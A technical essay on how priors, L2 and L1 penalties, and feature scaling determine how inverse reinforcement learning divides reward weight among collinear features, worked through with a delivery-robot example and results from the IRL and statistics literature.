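# How priors and regularizers split credit among collinear features in maximum-entropy and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

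## Reward weights, inverse reinforcement learning and collinear features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring the reward that a person or machine was pursuing from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. For many tasks, nobody can write that function. A taxi driver can show how to cross a city far more easily than state the penalty, in seconds, for a left turn. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine-learning algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000. Economists already had a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, which estimates people's preferences from their decisions over time. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields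 and find that they have converged on much the same mathematics.

Rawat and Rust argue for inferring preferences instead of copying behaviour directly, because a copied decision rule covers only situations like the recorded ones, while a reward makes it possible to compute what someone would do in circumstances that have never occurred. Their example from economics is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated the response to other rates. The largest published application of IRL they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. That is too many parameters to read individually, but many other rewards have a few dozen named features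 or fewer, partly so that their designers can read them.

### Linear rewards and the people who read them

A linear reward starts from a list of features, each a number that measures one thing about a step: metres of grass crossed, say, or whether the robot is close to a person. Each feature has a reward weight, and the reward of the step is the weighted sum. Adding up the steps of a whole trajectory τ gives

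R(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + … = θ·f(τ),

where θ is the list of weights and f(τ) is the list of feature counts, the total of each feature along the way. Some versions discount later steps, so that the counts become discounted totals. Two trajectories with the same counts earn the same reward, however different they look.

Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an imitator can perform as well as the demonstrator without knowing the reward weights. The demonstrator's expected reward is the weighted sum of its expected feature counts, so an imitator that matches those counts earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

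Designers often want to interpret the learned reward as well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a reward to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 counts such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then converted the weights into seconds and charted them for each kind of turn and road. In a more recent use at the payments company Ant International, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) inferred a reward from fraudsters' behaviour. They chose a linear reward so that analysts could trace each score to a named behaviour, such as switching cards on the same device after a rejected payment. The analysts see each feature's contribution, which is its weight times its value. Contributions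 are safer to compare than bare weights, because a weight changes when someone measures the feature in feet instead of metres.

Robot builders also adjust fitted weights. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, fitted a linear cost to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people in powered chairs. They divided each feature by a scale so that equal weights mean equal influence, and they list one weight per term, including 3.00 for keeping to the preferred speed and 1.05 for avoiding acceleration. The designers changed several of these weights from their fitted values because a fit to single instants missed problems that build up over a run, such as the two chairs swapping sides.

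Learned weights are sometimes interpreted more strongly than the fit supports. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025), a study of drivers at intersections without signals, presents its learned weights as "interpretable insights into human driving behaviors", although all the shared weights started at 1 and stayed close to it. The paper attributes this to the cost terms already being on a common scale and in near-optimal balance. That may be right, but a weight that has hardly moved from its starting value is weak evidence about a driver.

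### The maximum-entropy model

To get weights out of behaviour, one needs a rule that links the two. The simplest rule, that the demonstrator always takes the best available trajectory, works badly. People make mistakes, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory equally good and so "explains" anything. Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with a probability model. Many probability distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrated feature counts on average. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require. In a world where actions have predictable outcomes, that distribution has the form

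P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all available trajectories and makes the probabilities add to one. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, and worse ones still happen. The odds between any two trajectories A and B are exp(θ·(f(A) − f(B))), so only the differences between their counts matter. Economists know the formula as the multinomial logit, and with two options it is ordinary logistic regression, which is why theorems from statistics carry over to reward learning so directly.

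For m demonstrations τ₁ … τₘ, the log-likelihood of the weights is

L(θ) = θ·[f(τ₁) + … + f(τₘ)] − m log Z(θ).

Its gradient follows in one step. Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the average of the feature counts under the model's own probabilities, so

∇L(θ) = (demonstrated feature counts) − m × (feature counts the model expects per trajectory).

If the demonstrators crossed less grass than the current weights predict, the grass weight goes down, and the adjustment ends when the predicted and observed totals match. The log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so a search cannot get stuck at one. The method is still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies the same likelihood and gradient to a grid of grass, rock and water tiles, and plots the learned terrain weights beside the true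 ones.

The formula is only an approximation when actions have random outcomes. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, handles random outcomes correctly, and Gleave and Toyer show that the two methods agree when outcomes are deterministic.

### A shortcut with two features

In the grid that Shah and colleagues use, each tile has exactly one terrain type, so a step onto grass is never also a step onto rock. In real environments, features can occur together. For example, a delivery robot might learn from a demonstrator who steers it by remote control and chooses on every trip between a paved route and a shortcut. The routes are alike except that the shortcut adds one unit each of two features, "grass" and "near flower bed". The grass runs alongside the flower bed, so the robot always encounters the two features together. The demonstrator takes the shortcut on 12 trips out of 100.

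Under the maximum-entropy model the chance of the shortcut is

P(shortcut) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_grass + θ_bed))).

Setting this to 0.12 gives θ_grass + θ_bed = log(0.12/0.88) = −1.99, or about −2. 100 trips are enough to estimate this combined weight fairly well. The two weights enter the formula only through their sum, so every pair that adds up to −2 fits the trips equally well. The last column below gives each pair's prediction for a choice the demonstrator never faced, between a paved path beside a flower bed and an otherwise equal path away from it.

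| Grass weight | Flower-bed weight | Chance of the shortcut | How a designer would read it | Chance of the path beside the flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 12% | Mild dislike of both | 27% |
| −2 | 0 | 12% | Avoids grass, indifferent to flower beds | 50% |
| 0 | −2 | 12% | Indifferent to grass, avoids flower beds | 12% |
| −5 | 3 | 12% | Strongly avoids grass, seeks out flower beds | 95% |

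All four pairs give the 100 recorded trips a log-likelihood of −36.7, but they correspond to people with quite different aims. One wants to keep mud off the wheels, for example, and another wants to protect the flowers. The robot would act differently for these people if it came to a flower bed without grass.

More fitting does not help, because the gradient's two components are equal at every setting of the weights. With both weights at zero, for example, the model expects 50 shortcuts in 100 trips and the demonstrator took 12, so the gradient is 12 − 50 = −38 for both grass and the flower bed, which have the same counts. Fitting therefore changes the sum of the weights but never moves weight from one feature to the other. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount is a flat direction, meaning that it leaves the probability of the demonstrations unchanged. The second derivative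 of the log-likelihood along this direction is zero.

Features like these two are collinear, meaning that across the options compared, one is a fixed multiple of the other or, more generally, a linear combination of several others. Maximum entropy selects a single distribution over trajectories but leaves the weights of collinear features ambiguous. In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the weights are Lagrange multipliers, one for each requirement that a feature's expected count match the demonstrated one. Two identical features impose the same requirement twice, so only the sum of their multipliers has any effect. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in an extended abstract also called *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee that the learned policy earns nearly the demonstrator's reward even where the exact reward function is "unrecoverable" from the data.

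The taxi study appears to contain collinear features. Its road data place each segment in one category of road type, one of speed and one of lane number. If those categories cover every segment, the miles by road type and the miles by speed each add up to the length of the route. Adding one second per mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting one second per mile from every speed category therefore leaves the cost of every route unchanged. This change preserves the differences in cost between road types but not their ratios, so a reader of the chart could safely infer how many more seconds per mile local roads cost than interstates, but not that they cost twice as much.

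Morales and Ferreri handled a redundancy among their own features by hand, giving a weight of zero to how far one chair is ahead of the other. The distance between the chairs and the bearing from one to the other already determine that quantity. The relation is geometric and not strictly linear, but they made the same kind of decision, choosing which of several overlapping features would carry the weight.

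### Priors and penalties

A Bayesian treatment states such choices openly. It begins with a prior P(θ), a distribution that says how plausible each set of weights is before anyone looks at behaviour, and combines it with the likelihood of the demonstrations D:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(D).

The result is the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) applied this approach to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one reward. Unlike the robot example, their version puts a separate prior on each state's reward, without using features, and models the likelihood action by action. The probability of an action grows exponentially with a constant times the total future reward of taking that action and then acting optimally, where the constant represents how reliable the demonstrator is.

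The second difference can change the probabilities of routes that overlap. Suppose three equally good routes join two points, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while their model gives each route a third. At a single fork with two routes, as in the robot's case, the two models give the same probabilities when the reliability constant is 1.

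Ramachandran and Amir propose several priors for different kinds of problem. Someone with no prior knowledge can use a uniform distribution between a lowest and a highest reward, or an unbounded flat ("improper") prior. Where most states probably have negligible reward, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior centred on zero. For planning problems, with a few valuable goals among many states of low reward, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. These priors all treat the states as independent. For adventure games they add an Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states and recovered rewards better than the uninformed priors in their tests. They give no rule for choosing between the Gaussian and the Laplacian, although the choice has large consequences for collinear features.

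Most practitioners never write down a prior. They add a penalty to the fit, usually to keep weights from growing too large, and the penalty is a prior under another name. The MAP estimate, the single set of weights with the highest posterior density, is

θ_MAP = argmax [ log P(D | θ) + log P(θ) ]
= argmin [ −log P(D | θ) + penalty(θ) ], with penalty(θ) = −log P(θ).

The term P(D) drops out because it does not depend on θ. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ makes the penalty Σθ²/(2σ²) plus a constant, which is an L2 penalty. A Laplace prior with scale b makes it Σ|θ|/b plus a constant, which is an L1 penalty. Morales and Ferreri, for example, subtract 0.001 times the sum of squared weights from the average log-likelihood of 900 sampled choices. Multiplying this objective by 900 gives the full-sample log-likelihood with a Gaussian prior whose standard deviation is about 0.75, truncated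 at zero because they also forbid negative weights. Even with a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is therefore a fairly informative prior on the size of every weight.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this equivalence to recast earlier IRL methods as MAP estimates, with plain maximum-entropy IRL as the case of a uniform prior. In a simulated grid with 36 features, plain maximum-entropy IRL produced weights at a distance of 6.05 from the true ones, yet the resulting behaviour lost only 0.33 in value relative to the expert's. Adding a Gaussian prior to the same likelihood reduced the error in the weights to 0.83 and the loss in value to 0.19. The comparison favours the Gaussian prior because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from that same distribution, and part of the improvement probably comes from the overall scale of the weights.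 Even so, someone who checked only the behaviour would have had little reason to doubt the maximum-entropy weights, although they were badly wrong.

For the robot the prior's part can be stated exactly. Every pair of weights that sums to −2 has the same likelihood, so when one compares two such pairs the likelihoods cancel:

P(−1, −1 | D) / P(−2, 0 | D) = P(−1, −1) / P(−2, 0).

The demonstrations do not appear on the right-hand side, so a million more trips past the same flower bed would determine the combined weight to several decimal places without changing this ratio.

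Even without a penalty, a program that returns two weights has to divide the −2 between them. Ziebart and colleagues used no explicit penalty in their taxi objective, but they note that their optimization method, exponentiated gradient descent, affects the weights much as an L1 penalty would. The method used by He and colleagues applies an L2 penalty, starts every weight at zero and clips each one to a fixed range. The demonstrator's behavior determines the combined weight, but the split between grass and flowers may come from the designer's choice of prior or from the solver's default settings.

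## Which feature correlations leave the weights undetermined

In the delivery robot's garden, grass and flower beds always occur together, so the log-likelihood is exactly flat along one line of weights. Most features in real rewards are only partly correlated, and the size of the correlation depends on where you measure it. Two features may vary together across all the recorded trips but vary separately on routes the demonstrator rejected. The curvature (second derivative) of the log-likelihood shows which correlation matters. It measures how fast the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The greater the curvature, the more closely the demonstrations determine the weights.

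### The curvature is a covariance

The demonstrated counts in the gradient are fixed numbers, so a second differentiation removes them and leaves only the change in the expected counts. Raising the weight θⱼ makes trajectories with a high count fⱼ more likely and the others less likely:

∂P(τ | θ)/∂θⱼ = P(τ | θ) · (fⱼ(τ) − E[fⱼ]).

Multiplying by fᵢ(τ) and summing over all trajectories gives the change in the expected count of feature i:

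∂E[fᵢ]/∂θⱼ = E[fᵢ · (fⱼ − E[fⱼ])] = Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ).

For m demonstrations the curvature is therefore

∇²L(θ) = −m · Cov_θ[f(τ)],

which is minus m times the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model's own distribution over trajectories. Along a change of weights u, it equals −m · Var(u·f(τ)). This is zero exactly when u·f(τ) has the same value on every available trajectory. If the trips have different starting points or destinations, the curvature is a sum with one covariance per trip, each taken over the routes available on that trip.

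For the robot, both counts are 1 on the shortcut and 0 on the paved route. At the fitted weights, the shortcut has probability 0.12, so each count has a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106, and their covariance is also 0.106. For u = (1, −1), u·f is zero on both routes, so its variance is also zero. The combined weight has a curvature of 0.106 per trip, or 10.6 for 100 trips, which gives a standard error of 1/√10.6, or about 0.3.

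Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the flat directions are the same at every setting of the weights. This is because an exponential is never zero, so every available trajectory keeps some probability whatever the weights are. The features and the environment alone determine which directions are exactly flat, and the demonstrator's behavior affects only the curvature along the others.

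### Routes the demonstrator did not take

Suppose the robot's garden has a third route, across a lawn, which adds one unit of grass and nothing else. The demonstrator again takes the shortcut 12 times and the paved route 88 times, and never crosses the lawn. Grass and flower beds are still perfectly correlated within these 100 trips, but the four pairs of weights that fitted equally well before no longer do.

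| Grass weight | Flower-bed weight | Log-likelihood without the lawn route | Log-likelihood with the lawn route | Lawn trips expected in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −36.7 | −64.8 | 24 |
| −2 | 0 | −36.7 | −48.0 | 11 |
| 0 | −2 | −36.7 | −99.9 | 47 |
| −5 | 3 | −36.7 | −37.3 | 0.6 |

A person who sometimes crosses grass beside flowers, but never crosses grass without flowers, seems to like the flowers. The evidence for this comes entirely from the route without flowers, which was available but appears in no demonstration.

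However, the evidence is one-sided. If the combined weight stays at −2, the likelihood keeps rising as the grass weight falls and the flower-bed weight rises, so no finite pair of weights maximizes it. The trips give only an upper bound on the grass weight, since a value above about −3.4 would make 100 trips without the lawn route less than 5% likely. The prior again determines how far below that bound the estimate falls. An option separates two features effectively only while it has a fair chance of being chosen under the model, and the curvature reflects this. At weights of (−1, −1), the correlation between the two counts across the three routes is 0.44, but at (−5, 3) the lawn route has almost no chance of being chosen and the correlation is 0.97.

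An unused route is evidence about the demonstrator's preferences only if the demonstrator could have taken it. If the gate to the lawn was locked, we learn nothing about grass from 100 trips without that route, but a model that lists the route as available will still infer a strong dislike of grass and a love of flowers. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, warn that people may not choose a road because it has low utility, but also because it is unavailable, they face a personal constraint or they lack information. They recommend removing impossible actions from the model, because a large finite penalty still leaves them available.

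In the original garden, by contrast, the environment makes the two features vary together, so no demonstration there can separate them, whoever gives it. Separating them would require demonstrations from a place where one feature can change without the other.

Such ties can be hard to see in the recordings. For example, a robot might deliver to many houses on a hillside, with "metres climbed" and "metres descended" as features. To a house 10 metres above the depot, one route climbs 10 metres and descends none, and another climbs 30 and descends 20. Metres climbed minus metres descended is 10 on every route to that house. Adding 1 to the weight on climbing and subtracting 1 from the weight on descending adds 10 to the reward of each of these routes, so the odds between them do not change. Across deliveries to houses at different heights, the two features may be only weakly correlated, but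 the likelihood is still exactly flat along this direction in the weights, because the demonstrator could not change the difference on any single trip.

### Variation that comes from chance

The covariance formula assumes that actions have predictable outcomes. When outcomes are random, some of the variation in feature counts comes from the environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour separate this part of the covariance from the part due to the choice of actions. For maximum causal entropy, only the part due to actions enters the curvature.

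Suppose a sprinkler replaces the flower bed and wets the robot at random on half of its grass crossings, and the demonstrator cannot tell in advance whether it will. Choosing the shortcut then always means one unit of grass and an expected half unit of wetness, so the choices determine only θ_grass + ½θ_wet. If 12% of trips cross the grass, about 6% end with a wet robot, and the correlation between "grass" and "wet" across trips is about 0.68. A designer who checked this correlation in the recordings would wrongly conclude that it is low enough to estimate the two weights separately. The weights would be separable if the demonstrator could see before choosing whether the sprinkler would wet the robot, because some choices would then be between wet grass and no grass, and others between dry grass and no grass.

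### Features that are almost collinear

Even a little independent variation between two features makes the best-fitting weights unique, but those weights may still depend mostly on the prior. Suppose each feature's count has variance v per choice and the two counts have correlation r. Along unit-length directions, each choice then contributes curvature v(1 + r) for the sum of the weights and v(1 − r) for their difference, and n choices contribute n times as much. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1 on each weight adds curvature 1 in every direction.

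If the log-likelihood is close to a parabola, the MAP estimate in each direction is an average of the maximum-likelihood estimate and the prior mean, weighted by their curvatures. Along the difference, the share that comes from the data is

nv(1 − r) / (nv(1 − r) + 1).

Along the sum, 1 + r replaces 1 − r. The table uses 100 choices and v = 0.1, close to the robot's 0.106.

| Correlation r | Data share along the sum | Data share along the difference | Choices needed for a 50% share along the difference |
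|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 83% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 9% | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | no number is enough |

At a correlation of 0.99, the data determine almost all of the estimate along the sum, while the prior determines almost all of the estimate along the difference. If the maximum-likelihood weights were −2 and 0, the MAP estimate would be about −1.04 and −0.86. The combined weight would barely change, but a person who avoids one feature and ignores the other would appear to dislike both about equally. Raising the data's share along the difference to 95% would take 19,000 choices.

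These numbers reflect how few trips distinguish the two features. If each feature occurs on 12% of trips, a correlation of 0.99 means that only about one trip in 470 has one feature without the other. One hundred trips will probably include none of these, and 1,000 will include about two. With so few, the parabola is a rough approximation, so the percentages are rough too. They also depend on the width of the prior. At r = 0.99 with 100 choices, increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises the data's share along the difference from 9% to 47% for the same demonstrations.

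General guarantees for IRL have the same limitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with linear rewards, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that in the standard case with predictable outcomes, no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. But they multiply the squared error in each direction by the curvature. In the example with r = 0.99, a squared error along the difference counts 199 times less than an equal one along the sum. They prove that this measure also tracks how far the predicted trajectories are from those of the best-fitting reward. It therefore suits imitating the demonstrator, but it understates errors that matter for interpreting the weights. Where a direction is exactly flat, their analysis treats weight vectors that differ only along it as equivalent.

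### Potential shaping and the scale of the reward

The literature on identification, which asks what unlimited data could reveal, mostly concerns two other ambiguities. The larger of them is potential shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the result for maximum-entropy models and traces it to econometric work of 2002. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward of action a in state s to

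r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. The long-run value of every action in state s then rises by the same amount, Φ(s). Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between actions, so they stay the same. Kang also states the converse: two rewards that produce the same policy in a given environment can differ only in this way, however rich the data. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole set of candidate rewards as a formula, with one reward for each choice of a function of state and time, and its approach to narrowing the set relies on priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards.

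The hillside robot is an example of shaping, with the potential equal to minus the height above the destination. Moving one unit of weight from climbing to descending changes the reward of individual steps, but the changes add up to the same total on every route. In the original garden, moving weight from grass to flower beds doesn't change the reward of any step, only how that reward is divided among the features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for linear rewards, a change of weights is flat exactly when the change in reward it produces is zero or a potential shaping, apart from steps that have zero probability.

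A linear reward with few features avoids most shaping, because a general Φ can take any value in each state and the features can rarely reproduce it. The usual remedy for shaping does not help with collinear features. Economists fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, such as replacing the engine in a classic study of bus maintenance. Kang proves that this determines the reward of every other action if the policy, the discount factor and the environment's dynamics are known. In the robot's case, the paved route already has a reward of zero, and that anchor determines the shortcut's reward of −2 but not how much of it comes from grass.

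The full maximum-entropy formula includes a noise parameter μ, so the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)/μ). Doubling μ and every weight leaves all probabilities unchanged. The usual convention sets μ to 1, which is why the scale of the reward does not appear as a flat direction in the curvature. Changing the scale multiplies all weights by the same positive number, which preserves their signs and ratios. A different split between collinear features can change both, as the pairs (−1, −1) and (−5, 3) show. Tran and colleagues caution that adding the same amount to the reward of every step is harmless when all trips have the same number of steps, but otherwise favours longer or shorter trips.

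Gleave and Toyer consider it safe to ignore the reward's scale and potential shaping, since neither changes the optimal policy. They point out that other ambiguities do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. The split of weight between grass and flower beds is one of these other ambiguities.

Whether such an ambiguity matters therefore depends on how the reward will be used. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, quantify this. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set compatible with the evidence and treat it as the true one. They propose instead to choose the output whose worst-case error over the whole set is smallest, and to report that error. If each of the robot's weights is limited to between −5 and 5, the compatible pairs have flower-bed weights from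 −5 to 3. The difference in reward between the shortcut and the paved route is −2 for every pair, so its worst-case error is zero. The difference between a paved path beside a flower bed and one away from it can be anything from −5 to 3, so the best estimate is −1, with a worst-case error of 4.

### When a coefficient can be interpreted

Transport researchers have long interpreted single coefficients. The standard example is the value of time, the ratio of the weight on travel time to the weight on money, which planners use to judge whether a faster road is worth its cost. Tran and colleagues accept this interpretation only if the model lists the options people really had and uses the right form of utility function, the researcher fixes the scale, and time and cost are exogenous, meaning that they do not depend on unobserved influences on the choice. Otherwise the weights include the effects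 of whatever the model leaves out, so an apparent preference for staying at home may really reflect childcare or a lack of transport.

A model can meet these conditions and still leave the value of time undetermined. If driving costs 10 cents per minute on every road, time and cost are exactly proportional across all routes, so drivers' choices reveal only the combined burden of a minute and the 10 cents it costs. Any value of time fits equally well. A toll on some roads would separate the two weights, provided the tolled roads were realistic options.

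More flexible models can also create collinearity. Tran and colleagues discuss a design that adds a neural network to a linear model with a few named features, to capture what the linear part misses. If the network receives enough information to reproduce a named feature such as travel time, the fit does not determine how much of the effect of time belongs to that feature's weight. They suggest preventing this by penalizing overlap between the two parts, centring the network's output or estimating the parts in stages. These remedies are also conventions for dividing credit, chosen to preserve the named feature's share.

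Tran and colleagues ask researchers who apply IRL to report which reward contrasts the data identify. In the original garden, researchers would report the combined weight of −2 with its standard error of 0.3, and state that the data do not identify the difference between the grass and flower-bed weights.

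## How L2 penalties and Gaussian priors divide weight

Researchers can report only the robot's combined weight of −2, but fitting programs usually print separate weights for grass and flower beds. With an L2 penalty, there is always exactly one best pair of weights, because the penalty adds the same curvature in every direction, including the flat ones.

### Weights as leftover mismatch

Write the penalty as (λ/2)Σθⱼ², so that λ = 1/σ² for a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ. At the best weights the slope of the penalized log-likelihood is zero in every direction, which means that for each feature j

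observed count − expected count − λθⱼ = 0, or θⱼ = (observed count − expected count) / λ.

Both counts are totals over all demonstrations. A model without a penalty matches the observed counts exactly. A penalized model leaves a small mismatch, and each weight is proportional to the mismatch for its feature. In *Exponential Priors for Maximum Entropy Models*, Goodman credits this condition to Chen and Rosenfeld's 2000 work on language models.

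Grass and flower bed have the same count on every route in the original garden, so their mismatches are equal and their weights must be too. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the 100 trips give each a weight of −0.95. The demonstrator took 12 shortcuts and the model then expects 12.95, so the difference of −0.95 equals the weight. A weaker penalty still divides the combined weight exactly in half. With a standard deviation of 10, the combined weight is −1.99, the same to two decimals as with no penalty.

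In *Ridge Regularization*, Hastie (2020) shows where the extra information comes from. Ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, gives the same answer as ordinary least squares with one invented observation per feature added to the data. In each invented observation, a single feature has the value √λ, and the other features and the response are zero. For the robot, this would roughly amount to making up trips that the real garden could never supply, with grass but no flowers or flowers but no grass, in which neither had any effect.

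### Features that differ on a few trips

Subtracting the condition for one feature from the condition for another gives the gap between their weights:

θᵢ − θⱼ = (mismatch of feature i − mismatch of feature j) / λ.

If each count is 0 or 1, only trips with exactly one of the two features contribute to the difference in mismatch. That difference therefore cannot exceed the number of such trips in the recordings plus the expected number under the model. When both numbers are small compared with λ, the two weights must be close. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99 and maximum-likelihood weights of −2 and 0, the MAP weights of −1.04 and −0.86 differ by 0.18 because the two features' mismatches differ by only 0.18.

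The garden with the lawn route shows that the weights are not always this close. The demonstrator never crossed the lawn, so the gap between the weights comes entirely from the probability that the model still assigns to lawn trips. The table gives the MAP estimates for the same 100 trips under three priors.

| Prior standard deviation | Grass weight | Flower-bed weight | Lawn trips expected in 100 |
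|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.14 | 0.19 | 9.3 |
| 1 | −3.04 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −4.68 | 2.66 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, where λ is 1, the gap of 4.04 between the weights equals the number of lawn trips that the model wrongly predicts. Under all three priors, the weights imply that the demonstrator likes flower beds, but the strength of that preference varies by a factor of 14. The combined weight barely changes, staying between −1.95 and −2.04.

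### The theorems of Zou and Hastie

Statisticians call the tendency of correlated features to get similar coefficients the grouping effect. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced the elastic net, a penalty that sums an L1 and an L2 term, and proved two results about the grouping effect in least-squares regression.

Their Lemma 2(a) states that identical predictors get identical coefficients at any positive penalty strength if the penalty is strictly convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two different coefficient vectors is below the average of its values at those vectors. To prove this, they suppose that the two coefficients differ and replace both with their average. The predictions stay the same because the predictors are identical, but the penalty falls, so the original coefficients were not optimal.

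The only property of squared error that this argument uses is that the fit depends on the sum of the two coefficients. The maximum-entropy likelihood has the same property, so the lemma carries over to IRL unchanged. For the lemma to hold, swapping the two coefficients must also leave the penalty the same, a condition its statement omits. Suppose the prior standard deviations are 2 for grass and 1 for flower beds. The penalty θ_grass²/8 + θ_bed²/2 is strictly convex, but averaging the weights (−1.6, −0.4) to get (−1, −1) raises it from 0.40 to 0.625.

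Theorem 1 covers predictors that are merely correlated. Zou and Hastie centre the response y, and centre and scale each predictor so that its squares add up to one. If two coefficients have the same sign and their predictors have correlation ρ, then

|β̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ| / |y| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where |y| is the length of the response vector and λ₂ is the strength of the L2 term. At ρ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 0.14/λ₂. That is a tight limit when λ₂ is 1 and a very loose one when λ₂ is 0.01.

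Their proof shows that the gap between the coefficients equals the inner product of the predictors' difference with the residuals, divided by λ₂. The mismatch formula above is the exact counterpart of this equation in maximum-entropy IRL. The bound itself does not carry over to maximum-entropy IRL in this form, because the last step of the proof uses squared error to show that the norm of the residual vector is at most that of the response. The proof needs the same-sign condition only for the L1 term, whose slope depends on the sign of each coefficient, so the condition is unnecessary with a pure L2 penalty.

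An equal split may not match the demonstrator's actual weights. Breheny's lecture notes, *Stability and the elastic net*, give the example of two neighbouring genetic variants that people nearly always inherit together, although one is harmless and the other highly damaging. Breheny regards splitting the effect between them as a reasonable compromise, since the data can rarely show which variant is responsible. Similarly, suppose the robot's demonstrator gives one of two features a weight of −2 and the other a weight of 0, and either feature is equally likely to be the one that matters. The equal split has a total squared error of 2. Giving all the weight to one feature at random has an error of 0 half the time and 8 the other half, or 4 on average. The equal split therefore has a lower average error, although it wrongly implies that the demonstrator cares about both features.

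### Equal splits need equal units

Suppose the shortcut's single unit of grass is ten metres long. If the designer keeps that unit for grass but records the flower bed in metres, the shortcut has a grass count of 1 and a flower-bed count of 10. The flower bed's mismatch is always ten times the grass mismatch, so its weight is ten times the grass weight. If we ignore the slight shrinkage of the total, the weights must satisfy θ_grass + 10θ_bed = −2 to fit the data. Substituting θ_bed = 10θ_grass gives 101θ_grass = −2, so the weights are about −0.02 for grass and −0.20 for the flower bed.

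| Flower-bed count when the grass count is 1 | Grass weight | Flower-bed weight | Grass contribution | Flower-bed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −1.60 |
| 3.28 (metres and feet) | −0.17 | −0.56 | −0.17 | −1.83 |
| 10 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −1.98 |

If the second feature's count is c times the first's, their weights are in the ratio 1 to c and their contributions to the reward are in the ratio 1 to c². A feature with larger counts produces the same reward with a smaller weight, so giving it the credit incurs a smaller penalty. If two features record the same length, one in feet and the other in metres, the one in feet gets more than 90% of the credit.

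Converting the units of a finished reward leaves each feature's contribution unchanged, but changing the units before an L2-penalized fit alters the contributions, because the penalty then acts on differently scaled weights. This also changes behaviour. A robot fitted with equal units takes the paved path beside a flower bed 27% of the time, and one fitted with the tenfold units takes it 12% of the time.

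The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this dependence on scale an obvious problem of ridge regression and gives the usual remedy of standardizing every feature first. Standardizing divides each feature by its standard deviation, which makes two exactly proportional features identical and restores their equal contributions. If the features are only nearly proportional, the result can depend on whether the designer computes the standard deviations over the demonstrations or over all available routes.

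Choosing how to standardize features is also a choice of prior. Larsson and Wallin (2025) show in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that dividing feature j by a scale sⱼ is equivalent to multiplying its L2 penalty by sⱼ². They focus on binary features. When these are uncorrelated and there is no noise, ridge regression on unscaled features keeps a fraction nq(1 − q) / (nq(1 − q) + λ) of the true coefficient, where n is the number of observations and q is the share in which the feature is present. With n = 100 and λ = 10, a feature present half the time keeps 71% of its coefficient, while one present 1% of the time keeps 9%. A rare concern can therefore look trivial only because it is rare. Dividing by the standard deviation raises both figures to 91% but makes estimates for rare features noisier.

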